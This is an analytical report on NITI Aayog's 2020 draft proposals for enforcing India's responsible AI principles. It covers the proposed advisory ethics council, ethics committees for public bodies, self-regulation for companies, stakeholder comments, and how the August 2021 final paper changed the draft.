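# NITI Aayog's 2020 draft on enforcing responsible AI principles in India

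## How India came to draft enforcement proposals, 2018 to mid-2020

In November 2020 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, released *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, a set of consultation slides on how India might get public bodies, companies and researchers to follow principles for using artificial intelligence responsibly. NITI Aayog proposed an advisory Council for Ethics and Technology, ethics committees for AI systems that the state buys or runs, and mostly voluntary rules for companies. It issued a final version in August 2021. In December 2026 India still had no AI regulator created by law, though NITI Aayog had not asked for one in the draft.

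NITI stands for National Institution for Transforming India, and *aayog* is Hindi for commission. The Union Cabinet created the body by a resolution of 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had written the country's five-year plans. The prime minister chairs it, and it advises the central government and the states. Parliament has never passed an act giving it powers. The cabinet can set up an office by resolution, staff it and give it a mandate, but the power to make rules for citizens and firms, and to fine those who break them, has to come from a statute.

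NITI Aayog's papers therefore do not bind anyone, including ministries. Its consultation slides have even less authority. NITI Aayog warned at the front of the enforcement draft that the content "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog". A contributor to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2020) called NITI Aayog's AI papers guiding documents and noted that the government had issued no national policy document describing a regulatory framework for AI.

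A legislature creates a statutory body by passing an act that defines its powers. For example, a 1992 act allows the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the stock market, to write regulations, inspect the books of the firms it supervises and impose penalties. An advisory body can do none of this, and its influence depends on whether someone with legal power takes its advice. But a government can create, reshape or close an advisory body without going to Parliament.

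India had no AI regulator in 2020, but AI was entering many fields that already had sectoral regulators, each with authority over one industry or profession. NITI Aayog's enforcement draft named several, including SEBI, the National Medical Commission, the Drug Controller General, and the pensions and insurance regulators. *Responsible AI #AIforAll* (2021), the February 2021 NITI Aayog paper that came out of the consultations, reports that SEBI had already issued circulars requiring market firms and mutual funds to report the AI and machine-learning systems they offered or used. SEBI wanted an inventory of these systems to guide later policy, and the circulars, issued in January and May 2019, set no standard of fairness or safety. The sectoral approach lets people who know an industry set its AI rules. It works less well for uses such as software that screens job applicants, which appears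 in every industry and has no obvious regulator.

### The 2018 strategy

In his 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to establish a national programme on AI. On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, a group of the government's most senior civil servants, asked it for a national strategy, according to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018). NITI Aayog put a discussion paper on its website on 4 June. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which unlike NITI Aayog had a law to administer, set up four AI committees of its own to work towards a policy framework.

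NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is mainly a plan to increase India's use of AI in healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. Amitabh Kant, then the think tank's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that it had deliberately left out specifics such as execution and cost because the recommendations needed wider consultation first. Ethics, privacy and security share one chapter of about five pages in a document of more than a hundred.

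Much of that chapter is cautious. NITI Aayog suggested handling bias case by case until researchers found a better method. This meant identifying the biases built into the data, assessing their effect and then looking for ways to reduce them. NITI Aayog preferred to address the opacity of AI systems with explanations that users could follow rather than by disclosing code, which few clients could read. For privacy, it recommended a data protection law, backed by sector-specific frameworks and self-regulation.

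The paper was more definite about liability and suggested a four-part scheme. Developers would pay for damage only if they had been negligent, rather than under strict liability, which applies however careful they had been. Those who had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve a product would get a "safe harbour", which would limit their liability or exempt them from it. Where several parties contributed to a harm, each would owe only its own share. Nobody could sue over speculative damage or the fear of future damage. All four parts favour the developer over the injured person, which is consistent with the paper's aim of speeding up adoption.

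What NITI Aayog proposed in 2018 by way of institutions matters for the later story, because in the enforcement draft it wrote that the 2018 strategy "proposes an Oversight Body". The strategy's own table of recommendations has no such entry. Under the heading of responsible AI development, the institutional items are these:

- a consortium of "Ethics Councils", one at each of the new AI research centres that NITI Aayog wanted the government to fund, to define standard practices and monitor whether the centres adopted them;
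- a Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability, to address ethics, privacy, legal questions, social sustainability and the competitiveness of the technologies developed.

The same part of the table includes sector-specific guidelines on privacy, security and ethics, which the government would develop with industry. The councils would have had authority over research centres that did not yet exist, but not over banks or police forces. The sustainability centre appears to have been meant for study. The strategy also describes an umbrella organisation, but its job was to guide research.

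The phrase in the enforcement draft looks like a generous reading of these items. One plausible source is a passage in the 2018 strategy's ethics chapter, where NITI Aayog cited Britain's new £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as an example India could follow. NITI Aayog used the centre as a model again in November 2020. The idea of a national body to oversee AI across all sectors took shape after 2018, and the 2018 strategy gives it little support.

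### The July 2020 draft

The next step was to draw up a set of principles, and the World Economic Forum played a large part. Its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in India organised the first workshop, on 13 December 2019, and helped run a second meeting, held online on 21 July 2020. The slides NITI Aayog prepared for the second meeting don't mention the first. The first workshop came to light through a request under India's freedom-of-information law, described in *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* by SFLC.in, a digital rights legal group. SFLC.in also learned that only two civil society organisations had attended, the Observer Research Foundation and Vidhi Legal. NITI Aayog later thanked the Forum as its "knowledge partner" and acknowledged legal input that Microsoft had made possible.

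NITI Aayog's July 2020 draft, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, deals only with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a specific task. NITI Aayog sorted the problems into two groups. Seven arise when a particular system makes decisions about people: engineers may not understand how it works, users may get no explanation, it may be biased, it may wrongly cut people off from services, nobody may be answerable for its errors, it may expose private data, and it may be open to attack. The other two, job losses and the psychological profiling of voters and other groups, arise from the spread of AI through society.

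The examples came mostly from abroad. They included Amazon's tool for screening job applicants, which discriminated against women, and DeepMind's use of data on 1.6 million patients without their consent. Exclusion is a particular concern in India, where the state delivers benefits on a vast scale. NITI Aayog pointed out that a system can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on other measures, so citizens lose services the state has guaranteed them.

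NITI Aayog then concluded that existing Indian law covered most of these harms, many of which were not new, but that the law "needs to adapt". Consumer protection law, for example, makes sellers accountable for their products, but there was no framework for deciding who is responsible for the decision of an AI system that several parties had built, trained and deployed. NITI Aayog added that some sectors might need their own laws, and that the state would have to explain how it reached administrative decisions when it used AI in them.

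This finding did much to shape what followed, since a government that believes its laws are nearly adequate has little reason to create a new regulator. It rested on a generous count of existing laws. NITI Aayog's slide on India's legal position listed the draft Personal Data Protection Bill under "What exists today?", next to the Consumer Protection Act and the Information Technology Act of 2000, although Parliament had still not passed the bill when the February 2021 paper appeared. The slide's entry for AI-specific guidelines or regulations was "Not yet defined".

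Seven principles were the core of the draft. The slides contained only their names, and in Tanvi and Prakash, in *Summary and Analysis of NITI Aayog's Responsible AI Report*, a reader could find the remark that NITI Aayog had not explained them further. NITI Aayog supplied the definitions in the February 2021 paper. In short form they are:

1. **Safety and reliability.** A system should work as intended throughout its life, with safeguards, and with redress and compensation for people whom it harms unexpectedly.
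2. **Equality.** It should treat people alike when the circumstances relevant to the decision are alike.
3. **Inclusivity and non-discrimination.** It should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of religion, caste, sex or another mark of identity, or unfairly shut people out of services.
4. **Privacy and security.** The data used to train it should stay private and secure, with access only for authorised people.
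5. **Transparency.** Its makers should record its design and workings and open them to outside audit as far as possible.
6. **Accountability.** Everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying it should answer for their actions, and should assess its risks and effects.
7. **Protection and reinforcement of positive human values.** AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony.

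An auditor could turn most of these principles into questions about a given system. The seventh is much harder to test because people disagree about which values are positive and what disturbs harmony.

NITI Aayog traced its list of AI principles to the Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that the morality that counts in Indian law is "constitutional morality", meaning the values of the Constitution, which judges must follow even when most of society disagrees. NITI Aayog reasoned that principles for AI should therefore come from the Constitution and the laws made under it. Its February 2021 paper cited Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law, Articles 15 and 16, which prohibit discrimination, and Article 21, which protects life and liberty and from which the courts have derived a right to privacy. The separate articles on equality and discrimination probably explain why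 equality and non-discrimination appear as separate principles. NITI Aayog also cited Article 38, on reducing economic inequality, which is a directive to the state that no court can enforce.

Deriving the seven principles from the Constitution gives them more authority than ethical slogans would have, but the legal effect is limited. A citizen can already go to court when a public body violates a fundamental right. Most of these rights protect people against the state, however, so a private company does not breach the Constitution by ignoring the principles. Another law or a regulator would have to make it comply.

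The July 2020 draft covers enforcement in one slide. In it, NITI Aayog recommended that a research institution keep the principles up to date as new uses and problems emerged, and guide the bodies that set standards and regulations for AI. The institution would have experts in technology, the sectors concerned, law and policy. The rest of the slide consists of headings for sector-specific guidelines and for enforcement inside each institution. The research institution would have been less like a regulator than the Council that NITI Aayog proposed four months later, though neither would have had legal powers.

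There seems to have been a longer version of the draft than the one on NITI Aayog's website. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, reported plans in the draft to fund research on responsible AI and to teach AI ethics at universities, and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, commented on slides about ethics committees. None of this is in the website version. The committees were therefore probably part of the plan by the summer of 2020, rather than added in November.

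In the Centre's response, *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon (2020) praised the draft as the first Indian policy document of its kind to refer to the Constitution and fundamental rights. But they found it unclear how ethics committees would fit among India's existing regulators or which level of government they would belong to. They also wanted the government to consider a moratorium on uses, including in policing and the courts, that had a high potential for harm and whose effects nobody could yet predict. SFLC.in was more critical, complaining that NITI Aayog had given no road map for AI legislation and had not explained what a citizen could do after an AI system had caused harm.

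India had not yet decided whether to create a statutory authority for AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India*, an article written after the July meeting, policy-makers had to choose between creating one and leaving the work to sectoral regulators and legislation. Regulators in health and finance seemed natural candidates because they could extend their existing remit. NITI Aayog was also discussing where to draw the line between self-certification by companies and regulation. The article, which was not a statement of the Forum's views, described self-certification as useful but no substitute for a more direct approach. In the consultations, experts most favoured sorting uses of AI by risk and enforcing the principles more strictly where the risk was higher.

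## What the November 2020 draft proposed

NITI Aayog released the enforcement draft on 18 November 2020, according to SFLC.in's *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"*. The draft has 34 slides, mostly bullet points with little argument connecting them. The think tank wrote it after a year of talks with experts, and on the last slide it thanked its outside reviewers: Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur; Arghya Sengupta and Ameen Jauhar of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy; a team from Google; and John C. Havens of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. The list includes no regulator or consumer group.

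NITI Aayog argued that India could not write one rule for all AI because the risk depends on what a system does and where. A driverless car may be unsafe, a lending model may discriminate, and software that looks for healthcare fraud may shut out people entitled to treatment. Face recognition can be harmless when it unlocks a phone but dangerous when used for surveillance. Enforcement also varies because each industry has its own regulators. NITI Aayog concluded that India needed a flexible, risk-based approach guided by an oversight body.

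The slide that makes this argument has a short table of regulators in health and finance. For finance, NITI Aayog listed SEBI and the pension and insurance regulators but left out the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks and other lenders, even though credit lending is one of the examples on the same slide. For health, it listed the National eHealth Authority, which did not exist. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's draft *Digital Information Security in Healthcare Act* would have created it, but Khurana (2021), in *A Use-Driven Approach to Data Governance*, described that bill as still in the works in June 2021. NITI Aayog may have meant the table only as an illustration, and it thanked the Reserve Bank for its input in the August 2021 paper. The problems still matter because the plan relies on existing regulators for enforcement.

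### The Council for Ethics and Technology

NITI Aayog gave the proposed oversight body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, seven functions:

1. Keep the seven principles up to date, and work with other bodies on ways to put them into practice.
2. Promote research on responsible AI, including studies of how AI systems affect particular communities in India.
3. Clarify what counts as responsible behaviour, through standards, guidelines and model tender documents.
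4. Give developers access to tools and data, such as software for Indian languages and safe ways to share data.
5. Educate officials, companies, students and the public about responsible AI.
6. Coordinate the sectoral regulators, help them identify risks, and look for gaps and contradictions in their policies.
7. Represent India and other emerging economies in international discussions.

Most of this is work for a research institute or a training college, but the third function comes closest to enforcement. NITI Aayog believed that uncertainty about what was acceptable had held back AI in India. It gave the example of healthcare, where developers lacked clear rules on patient consent, confidentiality, explanations and liability. The Council would work with regulators and experts to choose standards for priority uses. It would adopt international standards where they suited India and otherwise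 work with the Bureau of Indian Standards to adapt them or write new ones.

The government could then make those standards compulsory for public purchases. The Council would also write model tender documents covering risk assessment, responsibility, liability and intellectual property. A ministry can put such terms into a contract without a new law, and a vendor that wants the sale has to accept them. Procurement is probably the draft's strongest means of enforcement, because it relies on the government's money rather than on any legal power of the Council.

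The Council's members would include computer scientists, lawyers, experts from the industries concerned, social scientists and people from civil society, business and standards bodies. The government would help it deal with ministries, and it could bring in more experts. It would also cover other emerging technologies, such as virtual reality, because NITI Aayog thought AI blended with them too easily to be treated separately. NITI Aayog wanted "dedicated resources" for each function but did not specify a budget, how many members there would be, who would appoint them or which ministry the Council would belong to.

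NITI Aayog's stated reason for making the Council advisory was that existing regulatory instruments were "best placed to enforce rules, standards and guidelines". This argument has considerable merit, since a second authority might give firms conflicting orders. However, it does not address uses that have no regulator, such as hiring software. The Council was supposed to look for such gaps, but it could only try to persuade a ministry or Parliament to fill them.

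The draft cites two foreign models, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data. Both were advisory, like the proposed Indian body, but each had a feature that does not appear in NITI Aayog's slides.

The British centre was meant to become more than an advisory committee. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019) describes it as being in a "pre-statutory phase". The government had promised to give it a legal basis of its own, and the centre was to work out which powers it might need by then. The government also had to respond publicly to the centre's recommendations. That duty requires little of a government and makes advice harder to ignore, and NITI Aayog could have copied it without an act of Parliament.

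Britain later gave up the plan. John Whittingdale, then a minister, said in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), a written statement to the UK Parliament, that the centre's status as an expert committee was adequate. By January 2025 the centre had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, inside a ministry, and its staff announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that the ministry had divided their work among other teams.

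Singapore's council has a narrower job. It advises the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which has legal powers to regulate telecommunications and media and oversees data protection through a commission. According to IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the council has eleven members, including representatives of Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and helps write voluntary codes for companies. India had no data protection authority in 2020, and NITI Aayog did not attach the Council to any regulator.

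### Ethics committees for public bodies

The draft has separate arrangements for public bodies, companies and research institutions. For public bodies, NITI Aayog suggested that an ethics committee review the AI systems they buy and stay involved while they develop and run them. Each committee would:

- assess a system's potential harms and benefits, evaluate the plan for reducing the risks, and recommend whether to approve the system;
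- make sure that the public body develops, uses and maintains it in line with the principles;
- decide how thorough the review should be, and whether it needs an external audit;
- make sure that people have an accessible and affordable way to complain about the system's decisions;
- make sure that the public body protects whistleblowers who report unethical practices;
- follow a written procedure and keep a record of every review, with the risks, the plan for reducing them and the members' comments.

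The membership would vary with the system, but the slides include a model:

| Member | Main task |
| --- | --- |
| Chairperson | Answer for the committee's independence and efficiency, and get every member to take part |
| Member secretary, from the organisation itself | Make time for reviews and ensure that they follow proper procedures |
| Data science or AI expert | Identify risks at every stage from data collection to maintenance |
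| Sector expert | Evaluate safety, reliability and the complaints process |
| Legal expert | Evaluate the legal issues |
| Social scientist or ethicist | Assess the effects on the community, including its culture and religion |
| Stakeholder representative | Represent the system's users |

In the last row, NITI Aayog asked only for a representative of "the user community" on the ethics committee, which a department could read literally and give the seat to one of its own staff. The user of a program that detects welfare fraud is an official, while the person it may harm is the claimant. NITI Aayog made this distinction in its training plans, which have separate columns for "User" and "Impacted Stakeholder".

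The committees closely resemble those that review medical research in India, and both have a post called member secretary. The medical committees have more power, because the Indian Council of Medical Research's *ICMR National Ethical Guidelines* let them approve a study, send it back for changes, refuse it, or withdraw permission already given. NITI Aayog's committees could only make a recommendation. NITI Aayog still wanted its committees to be "accountable" for adherence to the principles, so a committee might have to answer for a system it had advised against.

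The medical committees are also more independent than those NITI Aayog proposed. According to NCDIR's *Composition of an Ethics Committee*, a poster from a national centre for disease research, more than half of the members should come from outside the institution. For clinical trials, the chair must also be an outsider, according to CDSA's *Ethics Approval*, part of an online guide for researchers. The Indian Council of Medical Research requires members with a conflict of interest to leave the room while the committee discusses the study. NITI Aayog wanted committees free of conflicts of interest but set no quota for outsiders and no procedure for handling a conflict. One weakness of the medical system is that the head of the institute hears appeals against a committee and can also dissolve it.

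The draft also leaves unclear whether a public body would have needed a committee. The terms of reference mostly state what a committee "must" or "should" do, but the slide that introduces the idea only suggests that procurement "may include" review by a committee.

### Companies and research institutions

NITI Aayog recommended voluntary self-regulation as a starting point for companies. It noted that Indian firms invested less in AI than firms in some other countries, and that nobody yet fully understood the risks under Indian conditions. It added that public awareness and market pressure had led companies in many countries to regulate themselves. The government would encourage firms to build ethics into their design process, following structures that standards bodies would define. A "carrot-and-stick approach" might add incentives, but the slides don't specify any rewards or penalties.

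These reasons are not very convincing. If the risks are unknown, somebody has to collect information about them, and a voluntary scheme gives companies little reason to report their failures. SEBI's 2019 circulars already offered a model for compulsory reporting. Market pressure works only if the public knows when AI has made a decision and what can go wrong. NITI Aayog proposed awareness campaigns in the same slides, presumably because the Indian public did not yet know this.

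The exception to self-regulation was for high-risk uses, which NITI Aayog defined as those with "the potential to cause significant harm to individuals". Adherence might become mandatory for these uses. The Council would consult regulators and experts, then decide which uses were high-risk and how companies should show that they were following the rules. Depending on the level of risk, a company would either declare its own compliance or undergo an audit by an independent third party.

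The definition is too loose to apply because it has no threshold for how likely the harm must be and no test of what makes it significant. It also does not clearly cover harm to groups or to society, such as the profiling of voters, which NITI Aayog had treated as a separate problem in the July 2020 draft. NITI Aayog evidently knew that the definition was unfinished, because in a note on the slide it asks the public to suggest a framework for identifying high-risk applications and practical ways to ensure adherence, both of which are central to a risk-based system.

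The Council's list of high-risk uses would not be legally binding until a regulator or Parliament turned it into rules, a step the slides omit.

NITI Aayog also tried to address the concern that compliance would be too expensive for start-ups. It cited young firms abroad that had kept costs down by giving responsibility for ethics to an existing manager, training staff with free online courses and using open-source tools. These are cheap ways to learn about the principles, but an independent audit costs more, and NITI Aayog did not discuss in the slides who would pay for it.

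Research institutions would extend their existing review boards by adding members with the necessary expertise or borrowing them from other universities. The Council would write model terms of reference with the Ministry of Education. Journals and conferences would ask authors for a statement on ethics. NITI Aayog also suggested that ministries could make adherence to the principles a condition of AI grants and fellowships. Like the rules on public purchasing, this would not need a new statute, and laboratories that depend on public money would find it hard to ignore.

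### An illustration: one credit-scoring model, two owners

To see how these arrangements would work, suppose a state agency that offers subsidised loans to small traders wants to buy software to score applicants. The vendor trained the model on past borrowers, few of whom were women, and it gives women lower scores than men with the same income and repayment record.

If the agency follows the draft, its ethics committee reviews the software before the purchase. The data scientist may notice the pattern, and the committee can call for an external audit and recommend rejection. The agency still decides whether to refuse the software, and it does not have to follow the committee's advice or explain why it did not.

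If the agency buys the software anyway and a trader loses her loan because of it, she can use the complaints process that the committee was supposed to ensure, but the draft contains no penalty for the agency. If the contract follows the Council's model documents, it should settle whether the vendor is liable, although that may help the agency more than the trader. She has a better remedy outside the draft, which is to argue in court that a public body has violated her constitutional right to equality.

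The vendor then sells the same model to a private company that lends through an app. The company needs no ethics committee and can choose whether to review the model itself. Nobody else can reject the model. The draft provides for no consequence if the company breaks a voluntary code it has adopted. The constitutional claim is also much weaker against a private company.

NITI Aayog did not classify credit scoring as high-risk or otherwise, but the Council might classify it as high-risk, which would be reasonable because losing access to credit can do serious harm. The lender would then have to sign a declaration or hire an auditor. The draft does not name anyone who would receive or check the declaration, or stop the lender from using a model that had failed its audit.

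In practice the job would fall to the Reserve Bank of India, the regulator missing from NITI Aayog's table. It had acted on digital lending five months before the draft came out, after borrowers complained of exorbitant interest, harsh debt collection and misuse of their personal data. It issued *Loans Sourced by Banks and NBFCs over Digital Lending Platforms* (2020), a circular telling banks and non-bank lenders to follow its code of fair practice whether they used their own platform or someone else's. They had to name the platforms they used, supervise them and tell borrowers how to complain. Outsourcing did not reduce their obligations, and the Reserve Bank warned that it would view any violation "seriously". It has since replaced the circular with its 2025 directions on digital lending.

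The circular supports NITI Aayog's claim that existing regulators are best placed to enforce rules. A lender has good reason to heed the Reserve Bank, which can fine it or cancel its licence, and it could not have escaped the circular by blaming an outside platform. But the Reserve Bank did not mention scoring models or discrimination in the circular, so the trader's problem would have remained. In its July 2020 research, NITI Aayog had noted a more direct solution: American credit laws ban discrimination and provide for explanations of adverse decisions. It did not propose anything similar for India in the enforcement draft.

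### Investigations, appeals and penalties

The draft gives nobody the power to investigate. The Council could not demand data, code or internal records from a company or a ministry. It would have to learn about problems from researchers, civil society groups and regulators willing to share what they knew. Whistleblowers might help, but the draft provides for their protection only in the terms of reference of the ethics committees, which cover public bodies. It would not protect an engineer at the private lender who knew that the lender's model was biased.

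The draft also provides no route of appeal. The complaints process comes closest, but the draft does not require it to be independent of the body that made the decision. If the agency rejects the trader's complaint, her only recourse is a court. A vendor whose product a committee has advised against is in a similar position. A medical researcher, by comparison, can take a dispute to the head of the institute.

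The draft also contained no penalties. NITI Aayog could not create any itself, but it could have recommended them, as it had recommended a data protection law in 2018. In the draft, it did not ask Parliament for new powers or ask existing regulators to use theirs against companies that broke the principles. The government could withhold money through public purchasing and research grants, but the draft gave nobody a practical way to enforce the principles elsewhere.

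## The consultation and the two papers of 2021

NITI Aayog at first allowed less than a month for comments on the enforcement draft. The slides were public by 17 November 2020, when the Press Trust of India, a news agency, reported on them in The Tribune's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* and gave the deadline as 15 December. SFLC.in, which dates the release to 18 November, objected that this was shorter than the 30 days in the government's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy and asked for a full document instead of slides. The policy concerns proposed laws, so NITI Aayog probably broke no rule, but four weeks is short for a plan that touches every industry. NITI Aayog's *Working Document*, the copy of the draft on its website, gives a later deadline of 15 January 2021.

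Two digital rights groups, SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), and two industry associations, BSA and NASSCOM, published their comments to NITI Aayog. They disagreed most about whether the principles should actually be enforced.

### What the respondents wanted

BSA represents the global software industry, and its members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Oracle. In a letter of 14 January, BSA (2021) supported the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology because it would only advise, but pointed out that the draft's title seemed to imply a regulator. It asked NITI Aayog to remove the references to enforcement. It argued that AI was at an early stage and that detailed rules could do more harm than good in such a fast-changing field.

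SFLC.in noticed the same mismatch but wanted the opposite remedy. It wrote that the enforcement mechanism would operate in a "regulatory vacuum" without a law behind it. That overstates the problem in fields that have their own regulator, but it is accurate for uses such as hiring software. BSA's argument is a good reason to keep rules flexible, but it does not show that nobody should have the power to apply them. Parliament can create an authority and let it write and revise the detailed rules, as it did with SEBI.

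SFLC.in also repeated its earlier complaint about the lack of remedies for citizens, and asked where the Council's work would end and that of the Reserve Bank, SEBI and the proposed Data Protection Authority would begin. The Council could not issue orders, so it could not have overruled a regulator, but it might have given companies different advice. The overlap with the Data Protection Authority was the most awkward, because the pending data protection bill would have let that authority write its own codes of practice on AI and privacy.

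The Internet Freedom Foundation concentrated on companies. *Going beyond hashtags*, its summary of its comments, makes four points: the principles should be concrete, NITI Aayog should settle how far the Council's role extends, the private sector needs "robust regulation", and the government should restrict certain uses of AI based on a risk assessment. The last point went well beyond the draft, in which NITI Aayog had not suggested that any use might be too dangerous to allow.

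BSA wanted fewer obligations even in public purchasing, where the draft was strongest. It asked NITI Aayog to limit its procurement guidelines to a narrow set of high-risk uses, to avoid standards specific to India, and to keep data sharing between companies voluntary. It also warned against favouring Indian products, which the draft had not proposed. BSA's members sell the same software in many countries, so a separate Indian standard would add to their costs. BSA argued that such a standard would also make exporting harder for Indian firms. The case for local standards is that a foreign test of fairness may not check for caste discrimination.

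BSA also asked NITI Aayog to work closely with MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry, from the first ideas to implementation. The two bodies had been competing for the lead on AI. According to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a committee headed by the prime minister's principal scientific adviser had decided in MeitY's favour in September 2020, two months before NITI Aayog released the draft.

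In a notice of 23 November, *Niti Aayog proposes Enforcement Mechanism for Responsible AI* (2020), NASSCOM, the association of India's IT industry, asked its members whether an oversight body was "necessary at this stage" and how effective it could be. On 9 December it arranged a meeting at which NITI Aayog's team presented the draft to executives and AI experts, and it sent in its comments six days later.

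By then NASSCOM seems to have accepted the Council, since it suggested that the Council help develop a market of people qualified to audit high-risk uses. India had no established market of this kind. This was a serious gap in the draft, because requiring an audit achieves little if companies cannot find a competent auditor. NASSCOM also recommended a five-level risk model developed by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Rules become stricter at each level, and the state bans systems at the top level. This directly answered NITI Aayog's request for a way to identify high-risk uses.

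### The February 2021 paper

NITI Aayog published the first of its two final papers, *Approach Document for India*, in February 2021, about a month after the consultation closed. The paper settled the seven principles and added the definitions missing from the July 2020 slides, which partly met IFF's request for concrete principles. A second part was to explain how to apply them. In his introduction, Amitabh Kant, the chief executive, wrote that this part would cover "enforcement mechanisms", while Rajiv Kumar, the vice-chairman, used the word "operationalization" in his foreword.

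NITI Aayog also explained why it was not rushing to propose an AI law. It wrote that governments generally kept binding rules for matters they understood well, which did not yet include the risks of AI. It added that laws against discrimination do not specify how a decision must be made, so they should also apply to decisions made with AI, particularly where the organisation using it already has a legal duty to be unbiased. That condition limits the argument a good deal, because a public body has such a duty under the Constitution but the private lender in the earlier example may not.

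Elsewhere in the paper, NITI Aayog discussed who should answer for an AI system's mistakes and noted that a "lack of consequences reduces incentive for responsible action". This is a good argument for penalties, and it is difficult to reconcile with voluntary self-regulation.

The paper's best example of control without a new law is a contract between the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme, and a vendor hired to build software that detects fraudulent claims. Because a false alarm could have denied a patient treatment, the authority did not allow the software to stop treatment. When the software flags a claim, it sends its reasons to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates while the patient receives care, so the flag delays only the payment to the hospital.

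The authority used the tender to give the vendor a reason to avoid errors. In scoring bids, it reserved 8% of the marks for the ability to learn from feedback, reduce false alarms and handle errors. It also tied part of the vendor's payment to the proportion of flagged cases that were real fraud. A vendor could have met that target by flagging very little, so the authority set minimums for the number and total value of frauds to be found. None of these terms required an AI statute, but they did require a buyer that had thought about the danger of errors. The ethics committees in the enforcement draft were meant to help buyers that had not.

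On 24 May, ANI, an Indian news agency, reported a speech in which Kant was still calling for "robust and reliable enforcement" that protected citizens, government and businesses. He also said any regulation had to be proportional to the risk and leave room for innovation.

### How the August 2021 paper differs from the draft

The final version came out in August 2021. Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, the second part of the series, turned the slides into a paper of numbered paragraphs, which at least met SFLC.in's objection to the format. The main changes are these:

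| Subject | November 2020 draft | August 2021 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Enforcement Mechanisms" | "Operationalizing Principles" |
| Council's field | AI and other emerging technologies | Possibly everything digital |
| Council's members | Experts in computing, law, social science and the sectors concerned, plus civil society, industry and standards bodies | The same groups, plus experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity |
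| Review of public AI projects | Ethics committee with model terms of reference | Possibly an expert body for a particular project |
| High-risk uses by companies | Possible mandate, with self-declaration or an independent audit | Possible mandate, with no fixed method of proof |
| Government research grants | May depend on an institution's adherence | May require a statement of impact |
| New legislation | Not mentioned | Possible "at a relevant stage" |

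The new title gave BSA part of what it had asked for, but the timing does not prove that BSA's letter was the reason. Kumar was using the softer word in February, after the letter, so BSA may have had some effect. But NITI Aayog could equally have chosen the title because it better described the advisory body it had proposed from the start. The text still used the old word. Satish and Syal wrote that they were identifying "mechanisms for enforcement", and they listed internal ethics boards, self-assessment and external audits as means of "private sector enforcement".

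The paper does not list or answer the comments NITI Aayog received. Kumar mentioned the public consultation in the foreword but described the paper mainly as the result of a year of interviews with experts and practitioners. None of the four organisations appears in the acknowledgements, but a Microsoft executive does, so at least one BSA member also had a more direct way to contribute.

The Council remained advisory. Satish and Syal reasoned that the government already had extensive machinery for regulation, procurement and training, and that India was at an early stage with AI, so parallel structures "may not be necessary". They wanted the Council to strengthen existing institutions without adding another layer of supervision. This suited BSA and answered NASSCOM's early question about whether India needed the body at all. It did not satisfy SFLC.in, which had wanted the Council backed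 by law, or IFF, which had wanted firm rules for companies.

The Council's powers did not grow, but its remit might now extend to "the entire digital space", with subgroups for particular technologies and sectors. The additional members fit this wider remit and also reflect risks that Satish and Syal had begun to consider, such as the environmental impact of training AI models and the use of AI in national security. Such a wide remit requires a large staff or clear priorities, and the paper provides for neither.

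Two of the new tasks could have mattered. One was to help regulators and ministries draft legislation on AI where needed, which would have given the Council a way to respond when it found a gap in the law. The other was to guide the states, some of which had moved faster than the central government. Tamil Nadu had adopted a policy in 2020 to evaluate every AI system with a scorecard before releasing it to the public. Satish and Syal wanted the Council to learn from such policies and write guidelines for state committees, partly so that nobody could exploit a state with weaker rules.

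The Council would also work with MeitY on policy and on training officials. In the draft, NITI Aayog had mentioned the ministry only in connection with cross-border data sharing. BSA would have welcomed the change, but MeitY's new role as lead agency is enough to explain it.

For public bodies, the largest loss was the ethics committee. The August paper replaces two slides of duties and a table of members with one paragraph, 3.45. It suggests that a government body "may" set up something like the expert committees that advise on complex projects, depending on the use and the circumstances. The members might include experts in computing, the sector, law and social science. The paper drops the seat for a representative of the users, the written record of each review and the protection of whistleblowers.

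The final version also dropped the committee's duty to make sure that people could complain about a decision. Satish and Syal recommended campaigns to tell people about their rights and complaints procedures, but they did not make anyone responsible for setting up those procedures in public bodies. SFLC.in had criticised the draft for its lack of remedies, and the final version weakened the only one it had, leaving the trader whose loan application a state agency rejects worse off than under the draft.

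None of the four had publicly asked NITI Aayog to drop the committees. The most likely explanation is in the paper's section on procurement, where Satish and Syal wrote that public purchasing in India was already slow and poorly monitored and warned against "adding more regulatory layers". They preferred specific indicators of a system's trustworthiness and ways to measure them. The health insurance tender shows that this can work. But somebody has to choose the indicators for each project, and the group that would have done so became optional in the final version, which did not describe its duties.

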